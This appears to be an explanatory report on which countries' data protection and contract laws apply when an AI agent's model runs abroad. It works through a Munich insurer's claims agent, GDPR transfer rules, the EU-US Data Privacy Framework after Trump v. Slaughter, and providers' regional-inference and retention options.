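# Cross-border AI inference: which country's law applies when an agent's model runs abroad

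## What crosses a border when an agent calls a model abroad

Cross-border AI inference means using an AI model that runs in another country. Inference is running a trained model on an input to produce an output, including any intermediate reasoning text. Most companies that use the largest models send requests over the internet to a model provider, the company that runs the model, whether or not it trained it. The provider's processors may be on another continent, and the request may contain a patient's file, a draft contract or source code.

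No single rule determines which country's law applies when a model runs abroad. Data protection statutes, contract law, surveillance powers and AI regulation depend on different facts, so one request can fall under the laws of several countries at once. An agent is a model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it finishes a task. Agents make the question harder because one task can take dozens of requests, and some of the data may pass to other firms that the customer never chose.

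### One claim, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an insurer in Munich uses an agent to handle accident claims, and the agent relies on a model that a US provider runs in the United States. One claim file is about 20,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and includes a medical report on the claimant. To decide what to pay, the agent reads the file, searches the web, queries an outside document service and saves notes to memory.

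Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a similar working system in which agents check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. They found that, even within one country, the agents added two points where customer data could leave the system, neither of which existed in the older rules engine. These were the store from which the agents retrieve documents and the model endpoint, the network address where the provider accepts requests. They call the endpoint the "hardest hop to constrain" because a third party often manages it, frequently in another jurisdiction, and because it receives whatever the agent sends.

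The insurer's software in Munich first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool the agent may use, and the claim file. It then adds passages from a store of policy terms and earlier claims. If the insurer hosts that store, it still holds all the data at this point, but if the provider hosts it, the insurer sent those documents to the provider before the claim came in. OpenAI keeps the searchable document indexes it hosts until the customer deletes them.

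The request travels encrypted, but the model works on readable text, so the provider or a subcontractor has to decrypt it before inference. For its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests inside the chosen region. While the model runs, the medical report is in the memory of machines in the United States.

Which company is responsible for the claim file abroad depends on how the insurer bought access to the model. Under EU data protection law, the insurer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the processor for customers of its own API (the interface through which a customer's software reaches a model). For Claude on Amazon Bedrock,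 or in the version that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor.

Before answering, the model writes reasoning text, also on the provider's side. This text can include information that isn't in the file, such as a guess that the claimant's back trouble began before the accident. The model then creates new information in the United States about a person in Germany.

The model's first output is usually a tool call, a structured instruction to search, fetch or save something. With a client-side tool, the instruction goes back to Munich, the insurer's software carries it out, and the result crosses the Atlantic in the next request. With a hosted tool, the provider's servers contact the outside service directly. A web search for recovery times after a particular operation can then pass from the provider to other websites, and a query about the claimant can pass to the document service,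 wherever that runs, without going back through Munich. Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside MCP server fall under that server's own retention policy. The document service then also holds the claimant's data, perhaps in a third country.

Several parties also keep logs. By default, OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or a serious harm makes it necessary. The insurer needs its own records to explain its decision later. Guda and colleagues attached a case identifier to every tool call, which lets an auditor reconstruct the whole decision. This is sound practice, but an outside tool could also use the identifier to link the calls.

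Last, the agent saves its notes. If it uses the memory tool in Anthropic's API, the insurer stores the notes itself and can keep them in Munich. Anthropic's Managed Agents service also hosts the agent's sessions. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, an insurer using this service can run the tools on its own machines, but Anthropic still stores the memory's contents and copies them to those machines for each session. Notes on a claim may therefore stay abroad long after the insurer has paid it.

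Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a clear promise to eligible API customers. The exceptions affect agents heavily because agents need stored state. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's arrangement covers uploaded files or hosted agent sessions. Anthropic also excludes its connector to MCP servers, and it requires limited retention and review for some models, which it calls Covered Models, as part of its safety work. Zero data retention governs only what the provider keeps after answering, so even where it applies in full, the model still processes the complete text abroad.

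Guda and colleagues limited what they sent to the exposed endpoint. Their software extracted the fields that an identity check needs, removed free text, and replaced personal details with placeholders whose key never left the controlled environment. They consider what then reaches the model to be no longer personal data. The system still resolved about four in five cases on the same day. This approach is harder for the Munich agent, which must judge whether a doctor's free-text account supports the claim. The insurer can remove the name and policy number, but it has to keep the diagnosis, dates and course of treatment, which together may well single out one person.

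### Why an agent sends more than a chatbot

A model called through an API does not by itself remember the previous call. In the usual arrangement the customer's software sends everything again each time: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the file, and all that has happened since. Suppose the Munich agent needs 40 calls to settle the claim, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of history, made up of tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The input then comes to:

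- claim file: 40 × 20,000 = 800,000 tokens
- history: 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 780,000 tokens

The company sends 1.58 million input tokens abroad for one claim. Someone who pasted the same file into a chatbot and asked one question would send just over 20,000, about 1/79 as many. Chatbots also resend the conversation, but people seldom ask forty questions about one file, and they do not add a new search result to each question. The total history sent also grows with the square of the number of calls. At 80 calls the company would send 4.76 million tokens, three times as many as at 40.

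Most of this figure is repetition. The distinct content is 20,000 tokens of file and 39,000 of history, or 59,000 in all, and the average token crosses the border about 27 times. For a lawyer who asks what the provider has learned about the claimant, 59,000 is the better number. The larger figure matters because the provider receives the medical report again in each of the 40 calls, and each call could in principle go to a different machine.

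Prompt caching lets a provider reuse its earlier calculations when a new request begins with the same text as a previous one, which saves money and time. The customer still has to send that text, because the provider must check that it matches. The provider also stores key/value tensors, the arrays of numbers that the model computed from the prompt. OpenAI may keep them in encrypted form on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, and it lists this among the limits to zero data retention. Anthropic holds them in memory, with cryptographic hashes, until the cache expires, and describes the retained material as limited metadata and hashed, non-text representations of prompts. Between calls, the provider's machines therefore hold data derived from the medical report, though not a readable copy of it.

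An insurer that wants to send less can let the provider store the conversation. With OpenAI's API, it then sends only the new material and a reference to the previous response. Over the 40 calls, fewer than 59,000 tokens would leave Munich, because the model itself wrote part of the history. In exchange, OpenAI stores the response data abroad for longer, at least 30 days.

### Reasoning text between calls

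The insurer faces the same choice about reasoning text, even though providers do not let customers read it. OpenAI offers a summary of the reasoning but never the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers can also see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, and the newest models show nothing by default. The insurer cannot avoid the choice by switching reasoning off, because several of the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, reject requests to do so.

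Yet the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call. If the agent has requested a police report from the document service, the model's next call must include the reasoning behind that request. Anthropic returns the full reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, in a field called the signature. The insurer's software cannot read this field, but stores it and sends it back unchanged with the tool result. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and gives the model the original reasoning. OpenAI by default stores the reasoning itself, along with the response. If the customer turns storage off or has zero data retention, OpenAI instead returns the reasoning encrypted, and the customer sends the complete history with every call.

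Both companies' main motive is to prevent distillation, for commercial and safety reasons. Distillation is the practice of training a rival model on another model's output, and the companies especially want to protect their models' reasoning. Privacy is a secondary motive. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that the encrypted blocks can contain private information that nobody would notice when inspecting a transcript. On Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a leaked transcript does not expose the reasoning inside.

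With storage off and zero data retention in place, the Munich insurer holds a complete encrypted copy of the reasoning about the claimant, which no one in Munich can read. The provider has the key but, apart from any cache, no copy. It decrypts the reasoning only in memory, for as long as the next call takes. The text and the ability to read it are therefore in different countries, which a question like "where is this data?" does not account for. The insurer would also have difficulty explaining to the claimant how the agent reached its decision, because it can produce only the inputs, the tool calls and perhaps a summary.

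### The facts to which laws attach

Lawyers speak of connecting factors, meaning the facts that tie an event to a country's law. Five of them matter for inference.

| Connecting fact | In the Munich case | Why a legislature might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Server location | United States | Local authorities can reach the machine |
| Provider's establishment | United States | Courts there can give the company orders |
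| Customer's establishment | Germany | The insurer decides what to send and why |
| People in the data | Germany, where the claimant lives | They bear the harm if something goes wrong |
| Market served | Germany for the insurer, the EU for the provider | Whoever sells into a market can learn its rules |

Real cases can involve more countries, for example when the provider signs its European contracts through a subsidiary in Ireland or the file names a witness in Switzerland. Statutes also combine these facts. EU data protection law applies to the insurer because it is established in Germany. The law adds duties when there is a transfer, which means sending personal data or making them available to a separate party in a country outside the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends partly on the market served.

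Server location is in some ways the least solid of the five, though it looks like the most solid. Under the default setting of Anthropic's API, inference may run in any geography with spare capacity, and the response includes a field that reports where it ran. If the applicable law depended on server location alone, it could change between the agent's eleventh call and its twelfth, and the insurer would find out afterwards.

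Law can also disregard the server's location, as it has for two decades in electronic contracting. In November 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. Article 6 locates a party at its place of business, and presumes this is where the party says it is unless another party shows that it has no place of business there. A location is not a place of business merely because it houses the equipment supporting a party's information system, or because others can access the system from there. Using a domain name or email address connected to a country also doesn't create a presumption that the party's place of business is in that country. Under this rule, if the Munich agent orders a repair from an Austrian garage through a model running in Virginia, the contract is between a German party and an Austrian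 one.

UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, has since addressed agents themselves in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template that states may enact. It covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome is not a ground for denying this. Under Article 8, the other side may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse a failure to comply with the law. The articles contain no rule on location, so if the agent accepts the garage's price, the insurer has accepted it wherever the model ran.

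The convention shows that a legal system can ignore a server's location without confusion, but it does not follow that data protection law should do so for the medical report. The convention was in force in only 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the model law in 2024, though more than 30 had enacted its substantive provisions. It also deals with contracts, where the parties mainly need to be certain whom they are dealing with, and they can learn little about that from a server's location. For personal data, the location can matter in itself, because police or intelligence services in that country may be able to seize the machine. The claimant, unlike the garage, also did not agree to deal with anyone's agent.

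### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Residency, localisation and digital sovereignty mean different things, though vendors and politicians often use the words interchangeably. Residency is a commitment that a company makes. Data residency means that stored data stay in a named country or region, and inference residency means that the model runs on processors there. OpenAI defines inference residency by where its GPUs execute the model. A customer can have data residency without inference residency. In Japan, for instance, OpenAI's API offers regional storage but no regional inference. Localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. Digital sovereignty is the aim of keeping a service free of foreign legal or operational control, wherever its servers are. If the US provider ran its model for the Munich insurer in Frankfurt and stored the data there, the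 insurer would have both kinds of residency but not sovereignty, because an American company would still be in charge of the service.

There are five views on which of these things should matter. The first is that data may go to any country as long as enforceable legal safeguards go with them. The second, regional inference, is that the model should run on processors inside the customer's own region, because the text is readable on those processors. The third is that certain combinations of data type and destination country should be banned outright. The fourth is that what matters is who can be ordered to hand the data over, not where the data are, since a court or an intelligence service can direct a company to disclose what it holds in another country. The fifth, and most demanding, is that only a model under local ownership and control is acceptable.

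## Letting data travel under legal safeguards

EU law already allows personal data to leave Europe as long as equivalent protection goes with them. The rules are in Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection statute. Article 44 allows a transfer only on conditions that preserve the level of protection people have in the EU.

A server's location is a poor guide to how well its operator protects the data on it. The Munich claimant gains nothing from a server in Frankfurt if the company running it is careless. Contracts and statutes can require a company in Virginia to use her medical report only for her claim and make it answerable to someone who can enforce that limit. She then loses little if the report is processed there. She can still sue the insurer in Germany, and the German authorities can still fine it, wherever it sends the file. Letting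 the data travel also allows the insurer to use whichever model assesses claims best, which matters to her too.

There is also some evidence that conditions on data exports can improve the law in the destination country. After the EU's highest court struck down an earlier data-transfer arrangement with the United States in 2020, the US government set up the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The legal scholars Christakis, Propp and Swire point out in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that this protection covers data sent under any of the GDPR's legal tools. If the EU had banned data exports outright, the US government would have had little reason to offer this protection.

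The main difficulty is that a contract can bind a provider but not the provider's government. Two EU-US arrangements have already failed for this reason.

### When a prompt counts as a transfer

Article 3 determines whether the GDPR applies. It covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as the insurer's in Munich, even if the processing happens elsewhere. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Lawyers apply these criteria to each processing operation, not to a company as a whole.

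The GDPR does not define a transfer, and there is little case law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has therefore set out its own test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer takes place when three conditions all hold:

1. The GDPR applies to a controller or processor (the exporter) for the processing in question.
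2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes them available, to another controller or processor (the importer).
3. The importer is in a country outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

This is the regulators' interpretation, and a court could take a different one.

When the insurer sends the claim file to the US provider, all three conditions hold even if the provider keeps nothing after answering, because none of them requires the data to be stored. The EDPB counts even data that only appear on a screen abroad as transferred, for example when a technician is troubleshooting. The guidelines do not discuss language models, but there seems to be little reason for regulators to treat text in a processor's memory more leniently than text on a technician's screen. Zero data retention therefore lowers the risk, but Chapter V still applies to the prompt.

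The test depends on who the parties are, so it has some odd results. If the claimant typed her own medical history into a US chatbot, there would be no transfer, because she is neither a controller nor a processor. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, an Italian who enters her address on a foreign clothing website. The shop must follow the GDPR if it targets the EU market, but Chapter V applies only once it passes her address on, for instance to a processor outside the EEA.

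The EDPB also finds no transfer when George, an employee of a Polish company, opens its database from his laptop on a business trip, because he is part of the company. According to a note in the National Law Review, this reasoning is not limited to business trips, so it may also cover an employee who lives abroad. The EDPB accepts that the danger from a foreign government may be just as great in these cases. It warns that a controller may have to stop such processing, or forbid staff to take laptops to certain countries, even though Chapter V does not apply.

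Support staff at a foreign supplier are in a different position from George. If a company outside the EEA, acting as a processor, can view data on European servers for support purposes, the EDPB considers this a transfer. On a literal reading, according to JD Supra's *Updated EU Data Transfers Guidance*, giving someone access is enough, even if it is never used. So if the Munich insurer's files stay in Frankfurt but an engineer at the provider's parent company in Seattle has a standing login for emergencies, the insurer or its European supplier has probably already exported the files.

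A service that runs entirely in the EU but has a US parent is harder to classify. In the EDPB's example, a Danish company hires an EU subsidiary of a foreign group. The subsidiary processes the data only in the EU, nobody outside the EU has access, including the parent, and the contract lets it act only on the customer's instructions or where EU or national law requires. There is no transfer, even though foreign law may allow authorities abroad to demand the data. If the subsidiary obeys such a demand, however, that disclosure is a transfer, and if it breaks the customer's instructions in doing so, it becomes a controller in its own right. Rüdiger and Adelberg (2023), writing for the law firm DLA Piper, point out that this is awkward for customers. Article 28 allows them to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so they have to judge in advance whether the subsidiary would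 resist a demand. Foreign ownership therefore matters when the insurer chooses a supplier, though it does not by itself make Chapter V apply.

### The legal tools, in order

Once there is a transfer, the exporter first checks for an adequacy decision under Article 45, the European Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a decision can also cover a territory, one sector or an international organisation, and that the exporter then needs no further safeguards. For the United States, the current decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and publicly promised to follow its principles. The Munich insurer therefore has to check that its provider takes part.

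Without an adequacy decision, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, one of the safeguards in Article 46. The Commission wrote the current text in 2021, with versions for different relationships, such as controller to processor and processor to processor. According to Christakis and colleagues, most EU-US transfers already rely on these clauses. The people whose data is transferred can enforce the clauses, and the exporter is supervised by its data protection authority. If the importer can no longer comply, the exporter has to suspend the transfer.

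The clauses also require the parties to carry out a transfer impact assessment. The parties record what data go where and for what purpose, then assess whether law and practice in the destination country would prevent the importer from complying with the clauses. For the United States, they must consider surveillance and disclosure law. If the clauses alone do not give essentially equivalent protection, the parties must add supplementary measures or stop the transfer. Encryption is the usual measure, but it helps less with inference because the provider has to decrypt the prompt. Zero data retention is useful because it leaves the provider with little data that authorities can demand.

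The Commission designed the 2021 clauses for importers outside the GDPR's scope, which leaves a gap for foreign companies that fall within it because they serve people in the EU. In 2023 the EDPB reported that the Commission was preparing another set for these companies. The new set would cover problems the GDPR alone cannot solve, such as conflicting foreign laws and the difficulty of enforcing a claim abroad.

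Binding corporate rules are internal rules that a data protection authority has approved for a corporate group. They suit a provider that moves data among its own companies, for instance from an Irish subsidiary to the US parent. The insurer cannot write them for a provider outside its group. Article 46 also allows codes of conduct, certification schemes and individually drafted clauses.

The last option is to use the exceptions in Article 49, which allow transfers without equivalent protection. They cover specific situations, such as explicit consent or a transfer necessary to perform a contract. For example, a travel agency that books a room in New York has to give the hotel the guest's name. The Munich insurer would struggle to show that its transfer is necessary, because it can settle a claim without an American model, though more slowly. Consent is also a poor basis for routine work,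 because the claimant could refuse it or withdraw it halfway through the agent's 40 calls.

### Tools that the agent chooses for itself

All of this assumes that the exporter knows who will receive the data, but an agent may not choose the recipient until it is already working on the claim. Article 44 applies the same conditions to onward transfers, in which an importer passes the data to another party in the same or another country outside the EEA. A processor may export data only on the controller's documented instructions. When a processor in the EU hands work to a sub-processor abroad, the EDPB treats the processor as the exporter but also holds the controller responsible.

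| How the data leave | Sender | Recipient | What the insurer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich calls the US provider | Insurer | Provider | Adequacy or standard clauses |
| Munich buys from the provider's Irish subsidiary | Subsidiary | US parent | A contract that permits the sub-processor and the transfer |
| The insurer's software calls a document service abroad | Insurer | Document service | Its own safeguards with that service |
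| The provider's servers call the document service | Provider | Document service | Instructions and safeguards that cover the onward transfer |

The provider's own sub-processors are easier to handle, because the provider can list them and pass on its contractual duties to them. An outside MCP server is harder. OpenAI warns that such a server's own retention policy applies, which suggests that OpenAI regards the server as the customer's supplier. If so, the insurer needs its own agreement with whoever runs the server.

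Data protection authorities have begun to address agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists a November 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and three papers by the British, Spanish and Turkish authorities from between January and March 2026. Under the Spanish guide, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the controller has to provide Chapter V safeguards if an agent causes additional international transfers. If the controller cannot provide them, it should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another kind.

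The AEPD classifies an outside service by what the agent sends or fetches. If the Munich agent searches for recovery times after knee surgery, and the search service cannot link the query to anyone, the service has no role under data protection law. If the agent sends the claimant's report to a translation service, that service is a processor. A public register that supplies personal data about the claimant is normally a separate controller. Each relationship needs different paperwork, so a small change in how the agent words a query can change which contract the insurer must have signed beforehand.

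The agent cannot negotiate that contract during the claim, so the AEPD recommends a whitelist of approved services, with tighter limits for particular tasks. It treats each tool call as a partial output of the system, which the user may never see, and suggests that software check the contents before they are sent. A person should approve calls with serious consequences. The AEPD also warns against letting an agent give consent without some control. This warning would rule out an agent that, on its own, clicks "accept" on a new service's terms and uploads the medical report.

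A whitelist can become outdated without any decision by the insurer. A supplier may update a tool, which the AEPD says can lead to uncontrolled international transfers. The AEPD advises controllers to decide when updates go live and to be able to reverse them. The insurer must also keep its records of processing up to date and, as Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* notes, tell people about new recipients and international transfers.

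These precautions make an agent less useful. If the accident happened in a country where the insurer has no approved source of police reports, the agent has to stop and ask an employee, even if it has found a suitable service. The AEPD does see one way agents could make compliance easier, which is by continuously checking the terms of many suppliers. These checks could alert the insurer when a tool's hosting country changes, but someone would still need the authority to approve the change.

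### The EU-US arrangements

The European Commission has found US protection adequate three times. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, annulled the first two decisions. It struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement, approved in 2000, in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020. The judgments are known as Schrems I and Schrems II, after Max Schrems, the Austrian activist behind both cases. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found both times that US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. Schrems II also required exporters relying on standard clauses to stop a transfer if they could not guarantee essentially equivalent protection.

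The Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. The Framework has a commercial side and a government side, a distinction that Christakis and colleagues think people forget too often. On the commercial side, participating companies promise to follow the Framework's principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces those promises. On the government side, a 2022 executive order limits intelligence agencies' access to the data, and the Data Protection Review Court handles complaints. Schrems I and II were about government access.

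Philippe Latombe soon challenged the Framework. He is a French member of parliament and sits on the board of France's data protection authority, but he sued in a personal capacity, as Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* reports that the court required US protection to be substantially equivalent to the EU's, but not identical. The court therefore assessed the Data Protection Review Court by the actual safeguards for its judges and gave less weight to the kind of legal instrument that created it. An article in the National Law Review notes that the judges seem to have considered US law only as it stood in July 2023.

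Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds, all of which concern government access. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent, and that the court is not a tribunal previously established by law. He also objects that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, and that the president may secretly change the purposes of such collection. A few days after the appeal, Nash's *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (2025) described the Framework as politically fragile and still untested at the Court of Justice.

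### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Until then, the law had allowed a president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The ruling threatens the commercial side because, as Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) explains, the Framework relies on the FTC for independent oversight of participating companies.

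On the same day, noyb published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, which argues that the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. For the United States, the Commission relied on the FTC, which its decision mentions 259 times. Since the FTC is no longer independent, noyb concludes that the Framework has collapsed.

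The next day, Schrems wrote to the Commission in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026) that the conflict would outlast the current US administration. Ending it would take either a unanimous change to the EU treaties or a change in US constitutional law. He also argued that the ruling applied equally to the Data Protection Review Court, whose independence rests on an executive order that any president can revoke.

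Christakis and colleagues reject the argument about the review court. The Supreme Court limited how far Congress may restrict the president, but the executive branch itself made the rules that protect the review court's judges. Older precedents, which the Supreme Court did not overturn, require the executive to obey its own regulations while they remain in force. The justices also did not decide how their ruling applies to adjudicators, and they kept an exception for "inferior officers", which Christakis and colleagues think covers the review court's judges.

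This seems the better reading of the ruling. It does not fully answer Schrems's point about revocation, because an administration could still withdraw the executive order or repeal the regulation through a public procedure. The Commission has at least made its adequacy decision conditional on these protections remaining in place. Noyb has a much stronger case on the FTC, on which Christakis and colleagues take no position.

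The EDPB is also concerned about the FTC. On 31 July, its chair, Anu Talus, reminded the European Commission in a letter (*US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026) that independent supervision is a key part of any adequacy assessment under Article 45. She pointed out that the 2023 adequacy decision expressly mentions FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked the Commission to assess whether the *Slaughter* ruling affects the Framework. She neither asked for a suspension nor called the decision invalid, as PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* stresses. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* even suggests that a fresh assessment could strengthen the Framework, though the organization has an interest in that outcome because it handles complaints for participating companies.

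Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports what officials from both sides said in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs the Framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect from the ruling. He said the commissioners could still enforce companies' promises and had a duty to do so. Complaints also go first to the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration, so few should reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely shared his confidence, though she said the assessment was continuing. She added that the ruling does not affect the GDPR's other transfer tools.

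Greenstein's reply does not settle the EDPB's question. An agency with all the powers it needs may still hesitate to act against a company the president favours if the president can dismiss its leaders for doing so. How much this matters depends on whether the Court of Justice regards an independent regulator as essential or as one safeguard among several. The General Court's flexible approach to equivalence would support the Commission's position, but Schrems could rely on the treaty requirement of independence.

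As of 19 November 2026, the Framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. Latombe's appeal was pending, and Schrems had not yet lodged the new challenge his lawyers were drafting. The Commission is unlikely to repeal its own decision, according to Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), so the Framework's future probably depends on the Court of Justice.

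### What the Munich insurer should do

On this view, the insurer may use the American model, but it should not rely on the Framework alone. Even if the provider takes part, the contract should include standard clauses that take effect if the adequacy decision stops applying. The insurer should complete the transfer impact assessment now, while it has time to change the system. The assessment has to describe what the agent sends, including search queries and saved notes, because much of the data is not in the first prompt.

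The insurer should then limit the agent to tools whose operators, locations and contracts it has checked, and tell claimants where their data go. It can remove names and policy numbers before each call and ask for zero data retention. It also needs a tested alternative to the American model, because it cannot realistically meet a duty to suspend transfers if the claims department cannot work without them.

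If the Court of Justice annulled the Framework because of the FTC, companies that had relied only on the Framework would immediately need another legal basis. In its June letter, noyb warned of such a "compliance cliff" and asked for a repeal with transition periods. The insurer could continue under its standard clauses, which do not depend on the FTC. According to Christakis and colleagues, Europeans could still complain to the Data Protection Review Court, because their access to it rests on a separate decision by the US attorney general.

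A judgment against the review court would do far more damage. The insurer's transfer impact assessment relies on the same protection against surveillance, so its standard clauses would be in doubt along with the Framework. Latombe's appeal, though it has drawn less attention since June, is therefore the greater danger to the insurer. If he won on those grounds, and no supplementary measure made up for the lost protection, the insurer would have to stop sending claim files to the United States. The agent might have to restart half-finished claims, because only the provider can decrypt the reasoning stored in Munich.

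## Keeping inference in the region

If the model ran in Europe and nobody outside it could see the claim file, a victory for Latombe would not stop the Munich agent. There would be no transfer, so Chapter V of the GDPR would not apply. The insurer would need no adequacy decision, standard clauses or assessment of American surveillance law, at least for the model. The rest of the GDPR would still apply, including the rules on health data.

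The case for regional inference depends more on where data is processed than on where it is stored, because the model needs readable text. During each call, the authorities of the country where the machine is located can most easily access the medical report. If that country is in the EU, those authorities answer to courts that apply EU law. A German court can also enforce an order faster against a company with staff and equipment in Germany than against one in Virginia.

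Purchasing departments like regional inference because it replaces a legal assessment with the yes-or-no question of whether data stays in the region, though few providers can answer with an unqualified yes. In *Request for binding confirmation*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Badri (2025) asked this on behalf of a German company that was building agents with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The company's compliance staff wanted a documented promise that no prompts, retrieved content, outputs, logs or safety signals would leave Europe.

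A European server is not enough to avoid a transfer under the EDPB's test. The insurer should also sign with the provider's European company and make sure that no engineer in Seattle has a login. OpenAI's and Microsoft's European regions both extend beyond the EEA to Switzerland, and a processor that passes the claim file to a separate company in Zurich is still making a transfer. The Commission has found Swiss law adequate, so this transfer needs little extra paperwork, but it puts the file outside the reach of the EU's courts. Regional inference also doesn't prevent a foreign government from giving orders to the provider's parent company.

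### Global, multi-country and single-region routing

A trained model is a very large file of numbers that a provider can copy to many data centres. Each request first reaches a router, software that picks a data centre with free processors from a permitted list. To keep inference in a region, the provider limits that list to data centres there.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, customers can choose among three kinds of routing:

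- **Global:** the request may go to any supported commercial Region in the world. A Region is AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Stockholm.
- **Geographic:** the request may go to any supported Region within a larger area, such as the EU, Canada or Japan.
- **In-Region:** the request stays in the one Region that the customer names.

The customer makes this choice by adding a short prefix to the model's name. From Sydney, for example, the prefix "au" keeps requests in Australia, while "apac" allows any supported Region in Asia and the Pacific. A programmer who copies the wrong prefix could send every claim to another continent and see nothing unusual in the answers. To prevent this kind of mistake, Anthropic's API lets an administrator list the permitted areas and then rejects any request that names another, according to Anthropic.

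Providers have good reason to prefer long lists because business demand follows office hours. Suppose Europe, the Americas and Asia each need 100 machines during their own working day and 40 at other times, and their working days do not overlap. Three separate regions then need 300 machines, but one global pool needs only 180, because only one region is busy at a time. Real working days overlap somewhat, so the saving is smaller in practice.

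Choosing a storage region does not determine where inference runs. The provider can fix a database's location once, but the router selects a location for each request. In October 2025, OpenAI offered storage in ten regions, according to an update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe*. Soon afterwards, VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that inference residency was still available only in the United States.

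### What the providers offer

OpenAI has since extended inference residency for ChatGPT's business and education customers to Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, the guarantee covered only GPU execution, the computation that produces the model's output. Ordinary processors (CPUs) could still do other work outside the region, such as routing requests, coordinating steps and extracting text from PDF or Word files.

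Text extraction matters most to an insurer. If an employee uploads the medical report as a PDF, a computer outside Europe may extract its full text before a European GPU processes it. OpenAI says it is developing broader residency options for customers who need stricter limits.

API customers need OpenAI's approval to use what it calls advanced data controls. They then create a new project and select a region. According to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*, the company handles the project's requests in that region and does not store requests or responses. Getting approval can be difficult. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *How can an API customer become eligible for EU data residency?*, a developer in the EU who had received only an automated email from the company asked what "eligible" meant in practice.

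OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero data retention for specific customers, after written notice. It would then keep those customers' content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs, so the insurer should ask which region those logs would be stored in.

Anthropic's own API was less useful to a European customer in October 2026. It offered two settings for inference, "us" and "global", and US-only inference cost 10% more than the standard price. Neither setting let the Munich insurer guarantee that its claim files would stay in Europe. Storage was available only in the United States. The storage setting also determined where Anthropic converted images and ran code, so photographs of a damaged car would go to the United States too.

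Large companies that use the Claude apps have a similar choice. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* describes a switch that covers all the apps, including background tasks such as naming conversations, at the same 1.1 multiple. The switch does not cover connected services such as Slack or Google Drive.

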